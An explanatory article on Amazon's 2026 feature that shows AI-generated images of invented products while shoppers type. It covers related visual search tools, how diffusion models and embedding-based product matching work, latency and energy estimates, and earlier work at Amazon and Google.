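# Amazon's AI-generated images in shopping search: how they work, the other visual search tools, and the dispute over them

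## What Amazon announced in June 2026

Amazon shows users of its US shopping app AI-generated pictures of products under the search bar while they type. A customer who starts describing a shirt sees pictures of invented shirts, which change with each further word. The products pictured do not exist, so they have no listing, price or seller. The pictures serve only to start a search, and tapping one brings up real products that look like it. The app invites customers to "find products that look like these AI images" (9to5Google, quoted in Weisberger, 2026, *Amazon uses AI to invent products you can’t buy*).

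Mihir Bhanot, Amazon's director of search, announced the feature on 3 June 2026, as the marketing news site PPC Land (2026) reported. In the announcement, Amazon gave two examples of the intended user, a shopper who can picture a product but lacks the word sellers use for it. One wants a shirt with a draped collar and can't think of the term "cowl neck"; the other wants a couch with woven side panels and doesn't know the word "rattan". This is a nuisance when people search by typing, since a seller may write "rattan" in the listing while the customer types "woven".

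The feature started with apparel and home goods, in the Amazon Shopping app on iOS and Android, for customers in the United States. Amazon said it chose these categories because the pictures work best "where visual details matter most", and it promised to add more over time. It mentioned only the app, so people who search Amazon's website on a computer presumably don't see the pictures. In a footnote, Amazon describes the feature as "rolling out", which usually means some customers get it before others. Amazon did not say how many customers had it on the first day, how many words someone must type before pictures appear, or which AI model generates them.

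### The ideas behind it

Amazon put the generated images in autocomplete, the list of suggested searches that drops down under a search bar while someone types, so customers see them before any results. A customer who has typed "flannel shirt" might see suggestions such as "plus size" or "lightweight". Choosing one of these normally runs a keyword search, which looks for listings whose words match the query.

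A text-to-image model is an AI model that produces a picture from a written description. Its developers train it on a very large number of captioned pictures, from which it learns which shapes, colours and textures go with which words. It can then combine these in ways that no training picture did, so its output need not match anything on sale. For example, it can draw a moss-green velvet armchair with rattan sides whether or not anybody makes one. A catalogue image, by contrast, is a photograph or rendering that belongs to a real product listing.

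In visual search, the query is a picture and the results are products that look like it. Amazon already offered this through Amazon Lens, the part of its shopping app that searches from a photo or the camera. Lens requires the customer to supply the picture, whereas the new feature uses a model to generate one from the customer's words and then searches with it.

Computers usually compare pictures using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a picture or a text, computed so that similar things get similar numbers. Photographs of two rattan sofas should get similar lists, while a leather sofa's list should differ somewhat and a kettle's should differ a lot. The search system computes the list for the query picture and returns the products with the most similar lists. Amazon says Lens Live, its continuous camera search, uses an embedding model to match what the camera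 sees against billions of Amazon products. It says that tapping a generated image brings up "visually similar products", but doesn't say how it finds them. It probably uses embeddings there too, though this is an inference.

### Eight tools, two of them new

Amazon's June post covers eight visual search tools, six of which were available before June 2026. Amazon attached the "rolling out" footnote only to the other two, the generated images and Shop by style. Several news reports treated most of the eight as launches.

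| Tool | What it does | First appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Generated suggestion images | Show invented products under the search bar while the customer types; a tap finds real products like them | June 2026 |
| Shop by style | Puts AI-generated collages of purchasable items, grouped by theme, into search results | June 2026 |
| Lens Live | Scans what the camera sees and shows matching products continuously | September 2025 |
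| Visual Suggestions | Offers descriptive picture filters while the customer types a broad query such as "flannel shirt" | By October 2024 |
| Text added to a photo | Narrows or changes a photo search with words, such as "like this, but in white" | By October 2024 |
| Lock-screen widget | Opens Amazon Lens's camera search from an iPhone's lock screen | 2025, probably by March |
| "More like this" | Finds products similar to one the customer taps in the search results | By October 2024 |
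| Circle to Search | Searches for a single item that the customer marks in a picture (Google has a separate feature of the same name) | By October 2024 |

The 2024 dates come from Amazon's *5 new visual search features* (2024), published on 2 October. It covers Visual Suggestions, adding text to a photo, "More like this", Circle to Search and product videos in search results. Amazon wrote that it had introduced these features "in recent months", so they may have launched somewhat before October. PPC Land dates Lens Live to 2 September 2025, when Amazon released it to tens of millions of customers on iOS. The Android version came later.

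The widget is harder to date. Amazon describes it in a guide to Amazon Lens, where it also reports that the number of Lens users grew by more than 50%. ETCentric's *Amazon's Lens Live Brings Real-Time AI Shopping to Mobile* (2025) attributes that figure to an Amazon explainer from March 2025, which is almost certainly the same guide. Chain Store Age's *Amazon continues Google competition with launch of new visual search features*, a trade report from 2025, also lists the widget, which makes it less likely that Amazon added it to the guide afterwards.

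Press accounts in June 2026 differed on which features were new. PPC Land called "More like this" "a new shortcut" and the widget "new for iOS only". India TV (2026) introduced readers to Lens Live and announced the arrival of Circle to Search. Retail Dive, a trade publication, got the order right, placing Visual Suggestions and text-plus-photo search in 2024 and Lens Live in 2025. It named Shop by style as the other debut.

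Amazon's own wording explains much of the confusion about which features were new. In October 2024, the company wrote that customers "can now isolate the item" in a picture by circling it, and in June 2026 it published the same sentence again, including the word "now". The passage on the widget begins "Now, you can" in both the Lens guide and the June post. A reporter working from the June post alone had little besides the footnote to distinguish old features from new ones.

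Some of the older tools changed a little. Amazon described Visual Suggestions in 2024 as "descriptive image suggestions" and in 2026 as "descriptive visual filters" that lead to a narrower set of results, which may be a redesign or only a rewording. In Lens Live, customers can now ask questions of Alexa for Shopping, Amazon's AI shopping assistant. This is a small change, because Lens Live launched with the assistant's predecessor, Rufus, already built in. The captions that describe a scene when the camera can't identify an item appear to be new, since Amazon's earlier account of Lens Live doesn't mention them.

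Both new tools involve AI-generated pictures, but they work at different points in a search. Shop by style appears after the customer has searched. Someone who looks for "women's silk shirt" sees collages in the results under labels such as "Urban luxe" or "Soft elegance", and tapping one leads to a page where the customer can buy the items, look at similar products or swipe to another style. Amazon calls the collages AI-generated and shoppable but does not explain whether a model redraws the clothes or only arranges existing catalogue images. Either way, the collages lead to items the customer can buy, while nobody can buy the shirt in a generated search-bar image. That difference is why the search-bar images drew nearly all the attention, much of it hostile. Android Authority's *Amazon’s new AI search shows imaginary items first* (2026) called them easily the most controversial item in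 the announcement.

### A search bar that had just changed

On 13 May 2026, three weeks before the announcement, Amazon replaced Rufus, a chatbot that summarised reviews and suggested purchases, with Alexa for Shopping. Customers had to click a blue and orange icon to use Rufus. Alexa for Shopping appears by default, and depending on what a customer types, the search bar may respond with a product comparison or suggestions written by a language model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Puts Alexa Inside the Shopping Search Bar in AI Push* (2026). People can ask questions in the main search bar "instead of opening a separate chatbot", according to Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026).

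The new assistant combines Rufus with Alexa+, the generative version of Amazon's voice assistant. It is partly meant to let customers continue a conversation on another device. In an example Axios reported, someone plans a child's science fair project by talking to an Echo speaker and later asks the app for the supplies without explaining the project again. PPC Land (2026) reported that the assistant would reach all US customers within about a week, in the app, on the website and on Echo Show devices, without requiring a Prime membership. Amazon's *Agentic shopping is here. What does that mean for advertisers?* (2026) reported that over 300 million customers used Rufus in 2025.

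By early June, Amazon's search box took not only keywords but also questions, which Alexa for Shopping answers, and descriptions, which produce images. Retail Dive noted that Amazon has kept its traditional search. Nothing in the June post suggests that Alexa for Shopping helps generate the images. Of the eight tools, Amazon connects the assistant only with Lens Live.

### How fast visual search has grown

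Amazon has published several growth figures for visual search, all from before the generated images. In October 2024 it reported that visual searches worldwide had risen 70% in a year. In the Lens guide it wrote that tens of millions of customers use Amazon Lens each month, up more than 50% in a year, and that photo searches had more than doubled in that time. In November 2025, according to PPC Land, Amazon said photo searches had more than doubled since 2023 and the launch of Lens Live had raised engagement with Lens by 13%.

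These numbers are consistent with each other, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. Apart from "tens of millions" of monthly users, they are all percentages, and Amazon has not published the number of visual searches or their share of all searches. Visual search could have grown 70% and still be a small part of the business. Some of the figures also overlap. Chain Store Age's 2025 report repeats the 70% claim in the same words Amazon had used the previous October, so it should not count as a second year of growth. The two statements that photo searches "more than doubled" may also partly describe the same increase, since one covers a single year and the other nearly two. PPC Land does not explain what Amazon counted as engagement in the 13% figure or what it compared.

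Visual search is also growing outside Amazon. PPC Land cites a 65% annual rise that Google reported in July 2025, close to Amazon's 70% from the year before. People seem to be getting used to searching with their cameras in general, and Amazon gives its own tools more credit than the figures support when it says the increase came "as customers use these new features."

This growth is also limited as evidence about the June feature because it measures searches by people who already have a picture, such as a screenshot or a photo of a friend's vase, and want to find the item in it. The generated images are for people who have only a description of what they want. Demand for searching with a picture gives Amazon a reason to try generated images, but it is poor evidence that shoppers want them.

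### Since the launch

As of December 2026, Amazon does not appear to have announced any new categories or countries for the generated images, any change to their design, or their withdrawal. It also does not appear to have published any results for them.

In the highlights of its 30 July quarterly report, Amazon (2026) did not mention the generated images or visual search, though it listed dozens of other items, including the average audience for NASCAR races on Prime Video. It did report that Alexa for Shopping's active users had nearly doubled in a year, that interactions had risen more than fivefold, and that US customers who use the assistant were spending on average over 40% more per order than those who don't. (The last figure may simply mean that bigger spenders are likelier to use it.) The omission is only weak evidence of how the generated images performed, since the feature had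 existed for just four weeks when the quarter ended on 30 June and companies choose their highlights, but Amazon would probably have mentioned a spectacular start.

Сизов (2026), *Amazon посилює боротьбу з використанням продавцями ШІ зображень*, is a Ukrainian account of a CNBC story about Amazon's labelling rules for sellers. Published on 26 July, it mentions the pictures as one of several AI features Amazon had launched and doesn't suggest that the company had dropped them. This is weak evidence that Amazon was still showing the pictures in July, and it doesn't establish whether Amazon was still doing so in December. Amazon could have shown them to more or fewer customers since then without announcing it.

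There is no public data on how many shoppers see the pictures, how often they tap one, or whether tapping one leads to a purchase more or less often than tapping an ordinary text suggestion. That information would settle most of the dispute. PPC Land wrote in June that Amazon might have to revisit the design once it had data on purchases, which Amazon has presumably been collecting since the feature launched.

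## How typed words become a picture

On 5 June 2026, two days after the launch, Amazon's public relations team described the generated suggestion images as "visual representations of the keywords customers are typing", according to Android Central's *Amazon clears the air about its AI-generated images*. These images illustrate a query, whereas a catalogue image shows a product that a seller offers to ship. A buyer who receives a product that looks different from its catalogue image therefore has grounds to complain.

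Visual Suggestions are easier to confuse with the new pictures because they also appear while the customer types. Each Visual Suggestions picture is a button for a word such as "oversized", whereas a generated image is itself the query. PPC Land's *Amazon's fake product images in search* (2026) calls the generated images "a qualitative departure" because Amazon's earlier visual tools found or filtered real products.

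Amazon and Google both use AI to make pictures for shoppers, but the garments in Amazon's AI-generated search images are invented. Google's virtual try-on tool starts from existing photographs of garments, which Google finds on websites, so the shopper sees an AI-generated picture of a real dress.

### One query, word by word

Amazon's public relations team used a rug to explain the feature. If a customer types "rug", the word specifies only the kind of object, but the model has to produce a complete picture. It fills in the shape, colours, pattern and perhaps a floor under the rug, usually with whatever was common in its training pictures, so the rug will probably be rectangular.

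"Round rug" specifies the rug's outline. "Round blue and cream rug" also specifies two colours, but not which one is the background, how much of each there is, or whether the blue is navy or turquoise. Neither phrase specifies the pattern, pile or fringe.

Customers can choose from a variety of generated images, according to *Amazon launches AI image generator to narrow search queries* (Walk-Morris, 2026). One might have a cream border and another a blue medallion. A customer who taps the image with the medallion adds a detail to the search that they never typed and may not have known how to describe. They may also add details they didn't notice or don't care about, such as the fringe.

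People don't always type the product first. Someone entering "round blue and cream rug" types four words before reaching "rug", and "round blue" could equally describe a cushion. Amazon has not said how it handles this. The feature covers only apparel and home goods, so the app presumably has to recognise a product type before it shows any pictures.

### From noise to a rug

Amazon hasn't disclosed its model or method, but it probably uses a diffusion model or a close relative called a flow-matching model. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (Zhang and Tang, 2024, updated through 2026), a survey of 490 papers, found that these two types lead the field in quality and control. The explanation below covers diffusion models in general, so Amazon's system may differ.

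Developers train a diffusion model by spoiling pictures and having the model repair them. They take a captioned photograph and mix it with random noise, like the static on an old television. The standard formula for the mixture is

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · ε

Here x_0 is the original picture, ε is the noise, and x_t is the noisy picture at step t. The number α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, so the picture fades while the noise grows. The model receives the noisy picture with information about its caption and estimates the noise. The developers adjust the model to reduce the error in its estimates. After many examples, it can remove a little noise from almost any picture, and the caption affects the picture that emerges.

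To make a new picture, the model starts with pure noise. *Energy Scaling Laws for Diffusion Models* (Iyengar, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into text encoding, denoising and decoding.

A text encoder first turns the query into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning. If the encoder has learned from many captions and pictures, "draped collar" should get numbers close to those for "cowl neck", so the model can draw the right shirt even when the customer doesn't know the seller's term.

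In the next stage, denoising, the model uses the text to estimate which part of the static is noise and removes some of it. It repeats this on the result, typically 10 to 50 times. The early steps tend to settle the outline and large areas of colour, and the later ones add texture. Many systems run the model twice at each step, once with the text and once without, and exaggerate the difference between the two estimates. This technique, classifier-free guidance, makes the picture follow the words more closely but roughly doubles the computation.

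Most systems save computation by denoising a compressed version of the picture, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. Encoding and decoding happen only once per picture, so they need little computation. Iyengar and colleagues calculated that denoising takes over 90% of the total even with ten steps.

One query can yield several different rugs that all fit the words, because each picture starts from different noise. This is a problem for a search bar, since a customer who adds "round" may find that the colours have changed too. Reusing the same noise for the longer query tends to preserve more of the picture, but doesn't guarantee it. Amazon hasn't explained whether or how it tries to keep its pictures consistent as a customer adds words.

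### Making it fast enough

Someone typing on a phone adds a word every second or two, so a picture that takes ten seconds comes too late. Image models at their usual settings are often that slow. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models that use 20 to 50 steps by default. When they compared two generations of Nvidia chips, they set time limits of 10, 30 and 60 seconds per request, which suit someone who has asked for a picture and is willing to wait.

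Measurements by Iyengar and colleagues give a rough idea of how much time a system can save by using smaller pictures, fewer steps and a smaller model. They recorded the energy their chips used, and dividing this by the chip's maximum power gives the shortest time the job could have taken. Their main chip, Nvidia's A100, draws at most about 400 watts. Flux, a large image model, used about 7,650 joules to make a picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels in 50 steps, which implies at least 19 seconds. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels in ten steps, it used 295 joules, or at least 0.7 seconds. Stable Diffusion 2, a much smaller and older model, used only 32 joules at the same settings, or at least 0.08 seconds. The real time was probably longer, because a small model rarely keeps such a chip fully busy.

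Cutting the number of steps saves the most. A developer can do this by distillation, training one model to imitate another. In progressive distillation, a new model learns to do in one step what the old model does in two. The developer repeats this to go from 32 steps to 16, then 8, then 4. Another approach, rectified flow, trains the model to take a straighter path from noise to picture, so it can take longer steps without losing accuracy. Zhang and Tang write that a model with one or a few steps may suit an interactive application with a strict time limit. Such models already exist. In *The Hidden Cost of an Image* (2025), Bertazzini, Albisani and colleagues measured 17 models whose step counts ranged from 2 to 50 or more.

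In the tests on Flux, which began at ten steps, each extra step at the small size added about 26 joules. By extrapolation, a version distilled to four steps would use about 140 joules per picture and take at least a third of a second. Few-step models usually lose some fine detail, which hardly matters in a thumbnail, and some variety, which might matter if the four rugs on offer all look alike.

Making a picture smaller reduces energy use by less than it reduces the number of pixels. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has a sixteenth as many pixels as one of 1024 by 1024, but Flux's energy use at ten steps fell only by a factor of about 5.5. Flux processes the text together with the picture at every step, and the amount of text stays the same when the picture is smaller.

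Amazon could deliver pictures faster by reusing them. Thousands of people type "round rug", so it could generate a few images of round rugs once, store them, and send them to everyone who types that phrase. Amazon describes the feature as generating images "in real time" and doesn't mention stored pictures. But storing an image costs so much less than generating one that it would be surprising if Amazon generated new rug images for each customer.

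A store of images works less well as descriptions get longer. Ten outlines, twenty background colours and twenty pattern colours make 4,000 kinds of rug, without counting details such as tassels. The customers Amazon had in mind, who describe a thing because they can't name it, are likely to type unusual combinations that the store lacks.

### Words that a picture can't show

Colour, outline, pattern and surface texture are easy to see in a picture. Many shopping queries also contain other kinds of words.

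Generated images fail most clearly on price, because a picture of a rug can't show that it costs under $50. Words about price may even make the image misleading, since a model trained on captions containing "cheap" could draw a shabbier rug for someone who wanted a bargain. The results will reliably stay within the customer's budget only if Amazon applies the price as a separate filter after the customer taps the image, and Amazon hasn't said whether it still uses the typed words at that point.

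Size is nearly as hard to show in a picture. A round rug four feet across looks the same as one eight feet across unless something beside it gives the scale, and even a sofa in the background gives only a rough idea. A picture can show proportions, such as the shorter legs of capri trousers or the loose fit of an oversized shirt, but it can't show whether a shirt is a size 14.

A picture can show how a fabric looks, but not its weight, its softness or how well its colour survives washing. A generated blouse may have the sheen of silk, but polyester satin has much the same sheen. Photographs of real products have the same limits, which is one reason shoppers read descriptions and reviews. A generated blouse has no description to check, because its fabric doesn't exist.

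Negation is a different problem, because a picture can show a cardigan with no buttons but the model may fail to draw one. Captions seldom mention what a photograph lacks, so during training the word "buttons" mostly appears with pictures of buttons. A customer who types "no buttons" may therefore get a cardigan with buttons. Newer text encoders should handle negation better, although Zhang and Tang report that image models often fail to use all the information in their text embeddings. Developers can also use software to detect the "no" and then use guidance to steer the picture away from buttons. Even if the picture is correct, the search for similar products could still return an otherwise matching cardigan that has buttons.

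Pictures help most when a search term has two meanings. *Supplementary material-ReStGAN* (Surya, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) reports tests of an image generator that Amazon's researchers built for clothing searches, in which "stretch pants" produced both medical scrubs and yoga pants. A text suggestion reading "stretch pants" would hide the ambiguity, but two pictures show it and let the customer tap the one they meant. This works only if the app shows both meanings. If all the pictures were of yoga pants, a nurse looking for scrubs would be better off with a plain list of results that included a few.

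Amazon seems aware of at least some of these limits, since it ties the pictures to descriptions of "color, texture, or pattern". It hasn't said what the app does with a query such as "cotton sheets under $40", where most of the words don't describe appearance.

### Earlier attempts at Amazon and Google

Amazon's researchers designed ReStGAN, the clothing generator that drew the scrubs, for almost the same purpose as the 2026 feature. Surya, Setlur and colleagues (2020, *ReStGAN*) wanted to show shoppers a picture that changed as they refined a search. In their example, the customer starts with "Black women's pants", then adds "Petite" and then "Capri".

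ReStGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a type of image model that was popular before diffusion. In a GAN, one network generates pictures and another learns to tell them from real photographs, which forces the first to improve. An earlier GAN called StackGAN treated each query separately, so the trousers could change completely from one word to the next. To prevent this, the researchers added a component that retains information about the earlier words, so ReStGAN could shorten the trousers while keeping the features it had already drawn.

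StackGAN often drew trousers in the wrong colour because ordinary word embeddings reflect how people use words, and two colour words can be used in similar ways even when the colours look nothing alike. The researchers therefore grouped the catalogue's colours by how similar they look and gave the model the colour group separately from the other words.

On a standard measure of how far generated pictures differ from real ones, ReStGAN's error was 86% lower than StackGAN's. Its score for getting the colour right was 113% higher. These are large gains, but the starting point was weak and the products were limited to jeans, shorts and other trousers. Neither score measures how useful the pictures are to shoppers.

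Amazon applied for a patent on the method in June 2019 and received it in July 2020. The patent, *Context aware text-to-image synthesis* (Surya, Biswas and colleagues, 2020), describes a shopper who searches for "blue pants", gets too many results, looks at a generated picture and changes the search words accordingly. Amazon's 2026 feature goes further by letting the customer search with the picture itself.

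It's unclear what became of ReStGAN. Amazon's June post mentions neither the paper nor the patent, and most image generators no longer use GANs. GANs produce a picture in a single pass, which is an advantage for a search bar, so Amazon may use a newer one, but a distilled diffusion model seems likelier.

Google released a comparable feature to the public first. Testers could use it from 2023, according to Engadget's *Google stuffs even more AI tools into online shopping*. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Shopping AI Vision Match* (2025) reports that it was then an unnamed part of SGE, Google's trial of AI-generated answers in search. In March 2025 Google named it "vision match" and opened it to all mobile users in the United States.

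A shopper using Google's vision match describes a garment, such as a "colorful midi dress with big daisies". Google then generates a few pictures of what it could look like and shows similar products for sale. Google's *Use AI to find exactly the right clothes* justified this by saying that more than half of shoppers had struggled to find a piece of clothing they had in mind. This is evidence that the problem exists, but it does little to show that generated pictures solve it. Engadget was unimpressed, describing the process as "googling it with extra steps".

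Google then planned to extend the technology from single garments to whole outfits and rooms. It said in *Try on styles with AI, jump on great prices and more* that these pictures would appear in AI Mode, its conversational search, from autumn 2025 and be matched against 50 billion product listings. When visual results reached AI Mode that September, Google wrote in *AI Mode can now help you search and explore visually* that "each image has a link" through which people can learn more. This suggests that those results were existing pictures from the web. Google may have given generated pictures a smaller role than it first planned, though this is a guess.

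Amazon's version differs most from Google's in when the pictures appear. To use Google's vision match in 2025, shoppers had to scroll to a prompt reading "Can't find it? Create it" or open the tool from a menu. Amazon shows pictures to people as they type a search, which makes the feature much easier to discover but also means that Amazon generates or fetches many pictures nobody wanted.

### Is it wasteful?

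9to5Google's *Amazon now generates images of fake products* called the feature "wildly wasteful in terms of the use of AI resources". The article gave no figure and Amazon hasn't published one, but measurements of other image models allow an estimate.

If the app shows four pictures at a time and replaces all four after each word, a customer who types "round blue and cream rug" triggers 20 pictures. That count is probably too high for this query, since "and" changes nothing, but customers also make typing errors and start again, which adds pictures. Bertazzini and colleagues found that the length of the description has no significant effect on the energy needed to generate a picture, so longer queries use more energy only because they trigger more updates.

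The estimate takes its energy per picture from tests by Iyengar and colleagues on an A100 chip, using the efficient 16-bit number format and no guidance. Those figures cover only the chip. Chung and colleagues note that AI chips account for 50–70% of a data centre's energy, so the estimate doubles the figures to include the rest. One figure for a large picture from the model Stable Diffusion 3 Medium is 2,282 joules, which the programmer Simon Willison equates with running a microwave oven for about two and a half seconds. One watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules.

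| Model and settings | Chip energy per picture | Energy for one search of 20 pictures | Time running a microwave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2, 256 × 256 pixels, 10 steps | 32 joules | 0.36 Wh | 1.4 seconds |
| Flux, 256 × 256 pixels, 4 steps (extrapolated) | 140 joules | 1.6 Wh | 6 seconds |
| Flux, 256 × 256 pixels, 10 steps | 295 joules | 3.3 Wh | 13 seconds |
| Flux, 1024 × 1024 pixels, 50 steps | 7,650 joules | 85 Wh | 5½ minutes |

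The settings in the last row would use enough energy to justify the word "wildly", but they would be far too slow for a search bar. A search without any stored pictures therefore plausibly uses between about 0.4 and 3 Wh. A 10-watt LED bulb uses 3 Wh in 18 minutes.

Other measurements give a similar range. Bertazzini and colleagues included the computer's processor and memory, and measured medians of 0.086 to 4.08 Wh per picture depending on the model, or about 2 to 82 Wh for twenty. The lower end of their range falls inside the plausible range. Chung and colleagues found that the choice of image model alone can change energy use twentyfold, so the uncertainty about Amazon's model matters more than any other assumption here. Newer chips make less difference. At equal time limits, Nvidia's B200 typically used 15% less energy for images than the older H100.

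The search uses a fairly large amount of energy compared with other uses of AI. A median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used about 0.24 Wh in 2025, according to *Google study directly measures electricity, water use and greenhouse emissions*. If a search uses 3.3 Wh, a customer looking for a rug would use as much energy as someone asking Gemini about 14 questions. Such figures go out of date quickly. The energy for that median prompt had fallen by a factor of 33 in one year, and image generation may also have become more efficient since these tests.

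Reusing stored pictures could greatly lower the total. If Amazon had pictures ready for the first three updates of the rug query and generated only those for the last two, the energy needed would fall from 3.3 Wh to 1.3 Wh. If 90% of all the pictures shown came from storage, the average search would need 0.33 Wh, or a little over a second of microwave time. At 99%, it would need about 0.033 Wh. These figures exclude the energy for sending and storing the files and for training the model. Common searches benefit most from storage, so Amazon can most easily avoid regenerating the pictures that people who already know what they want see and ignore.

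The feature looks more wasteful if one counts only the pictures that people use. If one search in a hundred led to a tap, each tap would use the energy of a hundred searches. That is about 330 Wh if no pictures came from storage, enough to run a microwave for more than 20 minutes. If 90% of the pictures came from storage, it would be about two minutes. Amazon hasn't published the share of searches that lead to a tap, which could change whether the feature seems wasteful.

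Amazon doesn't say how many searches would trigger pictures, but 100 million such searches a day at 3.3 Wh each would use 330 megawatt-hours, roughly the daily electricity use of 11,000 American homes. If 90% of those searches used stored pictures, the total would fall to the use of about 1,100 homes. Either amount is modest for one of the world's largest retailers, but it's still a lot of electricity if the pictures are useless.

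9to5Google also suggested having AI search the real product photographs Amazon already holds and show those instead. This would almost certainly use less energy, because Amazon would not have to generate pictures and could compute an embedding for each photograph once and reuse it for every customer. Generating pictures is worth the extra energy only if they help customers in a way that real photographs in the same place would not.

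## How a picture is matched to real products

A generated picture helps a shopper only if Amazon can find real products that look like it. A 2026 Amazon job advert, *Applied Scientist II, Visual Search Science*, describes part of the work as developing "multimodal retrieval systems that connect AI-generated images" to a catalogue of billions of products. "Multimodal" means that the systems handle more than one kind of data, here pictures and text. The advert also mentions diffusion models, which makes it more likely that Amazon uses one to generate the pictures. It doesn't name the model that does the matching, and Amazon hasn't confirmed which one it uses. The best public evidence of how the matching works is a 2024 paper by Amazon researchers about a system they tested on Amazon customers.

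### Comparing pictures as lists of numbers

Before anyone searches, the retailer runs its catalogue images through an encoder, a model that turns a picture into an embedding, and stores the embeddings. *From Pixels to Purchase* (2026) describes a search engine for home goods whose developers encoded over 200 million catalogue images. They started with an open-source encoder and trained it further on tens of millions of product pictures so that it could tell similar products apart.

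When a customer searches, the same encoder processes the query picture, and the system looks for the closest stored embeddings. In the home-goods system, another model first cuts the customer's photo into patches that each show one object. This step is hardly necessary for a generated picture of a rug on a bare floor, because the rug is the only object in it.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity. If each embedding is an arrow, this is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It equals 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The formula is

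cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the embedding of the query and p is that of a product. The dot product, q · p, is calculated by multiplying each number in q by the number in the same position in p and adding up the results. |q| and |p| are the lengths of the arrows, each equal to the square root of the sum of the embedding's squared numbers.

Suppose a customer taps a generated picture of a round blue and cream rug, and the encoder gives the picture the embedding (2, 2, 1). The embedding's length is √(4 + 4 + 1) = 3.

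| Product | Embedding | Dot product with query | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round navy and cream rug | (6, 3, 2) | 12 + 6 + 2 = 20 | 7 | 20 / (3 × 7) = 0.95 |
| Rectangular blue and cream rug | (2, 1, 2) | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 3 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
| Round blue cushion | (1, 4, 8) | 2 + 8 + 8 = 18 | 9 | 18 / (3 × 9) = 0.67 |

The round rug ranks first and the cushion last. Without the division by length, the cushion would rank above the rectangular rug only because its numbers are larger.

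Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, and a single number rarely has a simple meaning such as "roundness". Walmart's visual search uses 256 numbers per product, according to *Graded-Relevance Composed Multimodal Retrieval for E-commerce Visual Search at Scale* (Gupta, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026). Their model produces 1,024, but they trained it so that the first 256 also work well alone. Using only those makes searching faster.

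### Searching billions of products quickly

With 256 numbers per product, comparing a query with a billion products takes 256 billion multiplications. Large shops therefore use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which finds most of the closest embeddings while checking only a small fraction of the total.

One method sorts the products in advance into groups with similar embeddings. Suppose a shop has a billion products in 100,000 groups of about 10,000. The system compares the query with the average embedding of each group, then checks only the products in the 20 closest groups. That takes about 300,000 comparisons instead of a billion. Another method links each product to some of its neighbours, and the search follows these links to products closer to the query.

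Both methods can miss a close match, such as a rug in a group that the system skipped. This matters less for a generated picture than for a photo of a particular lamp, because a generated picture has no single correct match.

Lens Live runs on Amazon OpenSearch and SageMaker, according to Neowin's *You can now shop what you see using Amazon's Lens Live*. OpenSearch is search software that includes nearest-neighbour search, and SageMaker is a service for training and running models. Amazon may use the same tools for generated images, but it hasn't said so.

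The nearest neighbours form a shortlist, which a second system often puts into its final order. At Walmart, this system is a text-based ranker. A shop can also remove products at this stage, such as those out of stock.

In *Pailitao-MMSearch* (2026), Alibaba's researchers present a model that generates the codes of matching products directly from a picture and a written instruction, instead of looking up neighbours. Alibaba had not yet put this kind of search online when the paper appeared.

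### The system Amazon's researchers published

*Bringing Multimodality to Amazon Visual Search System* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) addresses a mismatch between customers' photos and catalogue images. A customer's photo might show a lamp on a crowded desk, while the catalogue shows the same lamp alone on a white background. Encoders trained only on pairs of pictures often matched the wrong thing, such as the background or a small patch of pattern. The researchers also noticed that results got worse in unpredictable ways when the catalogue lacked the exact product. Searches based on generated images could have the same problem, since the exact product pictured almost never exists.

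They used contrastive training, in which an encoder learns to give matching items similar embeddings and other items different ones. Each training example pairs a customer-style photo with the catalogue image of the same product. The encoder processes a large batch of these pairs at once and has to work out which catalogue image belongs to which photo. For one photo, the formula is

p(Q) = exp(s(Q, C) / τ) / Σ exp(s(Q, Cₘ) / τ)

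Q is the photo and C is the right catalogue image. The score s(Q, C) is the dot product of their embeddings, so it is high when the two are similar. The exponential function, exp, makes every score positive and widens the gaps between them. The sum Σ runs over every catalogue image Cₘ in the batch, including the right one. The main training runs had 32,768 catalogue images per batch. The temperature τ controls how strongly the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring image, and the model learns its value during training. The result, p(Q), is the probability the model gives the right product.

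In a batch of three catalogue images, the right one might score 0.9 and the others 0.6 and 0.1. If τ is 0.1, the right image gets a probability of about 95%. If τ is 1, it gets only 46%, because the formula then gives the three scores more similar weights.

The training penalty, or loss, is −log p(Q). It is close to zero when the model gives the right product a probability near 1, and large when that probability is low. The researchers also ran the task in reverse, picking the photo that belongs to a given catalogue image, and averaged the two losses.

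An encoder trained only on picture pairs can fail to learn what type of product a picture shows. In the researchers' example, the system matches zebra-print trousers to a zebra-print mouse pad. Few products in a batch have zebra stripes, so the encoder can usually find the right trousers by their stripes without learning to recognize trousers.

To fix this, they added a third encoder for product text such as titles. The two picture encoders share their parameters, so they are in effect one model. Training now aligns the photo with the catalogue image, the photo with the text, and the catalogue image with the text. The photo of the trousers must end up close to a title containing "trousers" and far from one containing "mouse pad". Both titles may contain "zebra", so matching the stripes is no longer enough.

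A second version adds a fourth encoder, for the short search phrases that customers type, and aligns all six possible pairs. The researchers wanted to bridge the gap between shoppers' words and the catalogue's, which is also the reason Amazon gives for its generated images.

For the three-encoder version, the team collected 100 million everyday photos of 23 million products from 17 countries. For the four-encoder version, they used the 57 million photos that had search phrases and paired products with up to nine phrases each, which made 400 million combinations. When a customer searches with a photo, the system compares the photo's embedding with the average of each product's picture and title embeddings, so a mouse pad with the right stripes scores lower because its title doesn't match the photo.

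### How well it worked

Zhu and colleagues tested the models with 46,096 everyday photos of 8,090 products, which they mixed in with a million others. The table shows Hits@10, the share of searches that return the right product in the first ten results. Each row includes the changes from the rows above.

| Model | Hits@10 |
|---|---|
| Small encoder trained only on pictures | 31% |
| Product text added to the training | 35% |
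| Training starts from a model that had already learned from Amazon's catalogue | 51% |
| Product titles added to the stored embeddings | 55% |
| Larger encoders | 70% |
| Further training with the fourth encoder | 79% |

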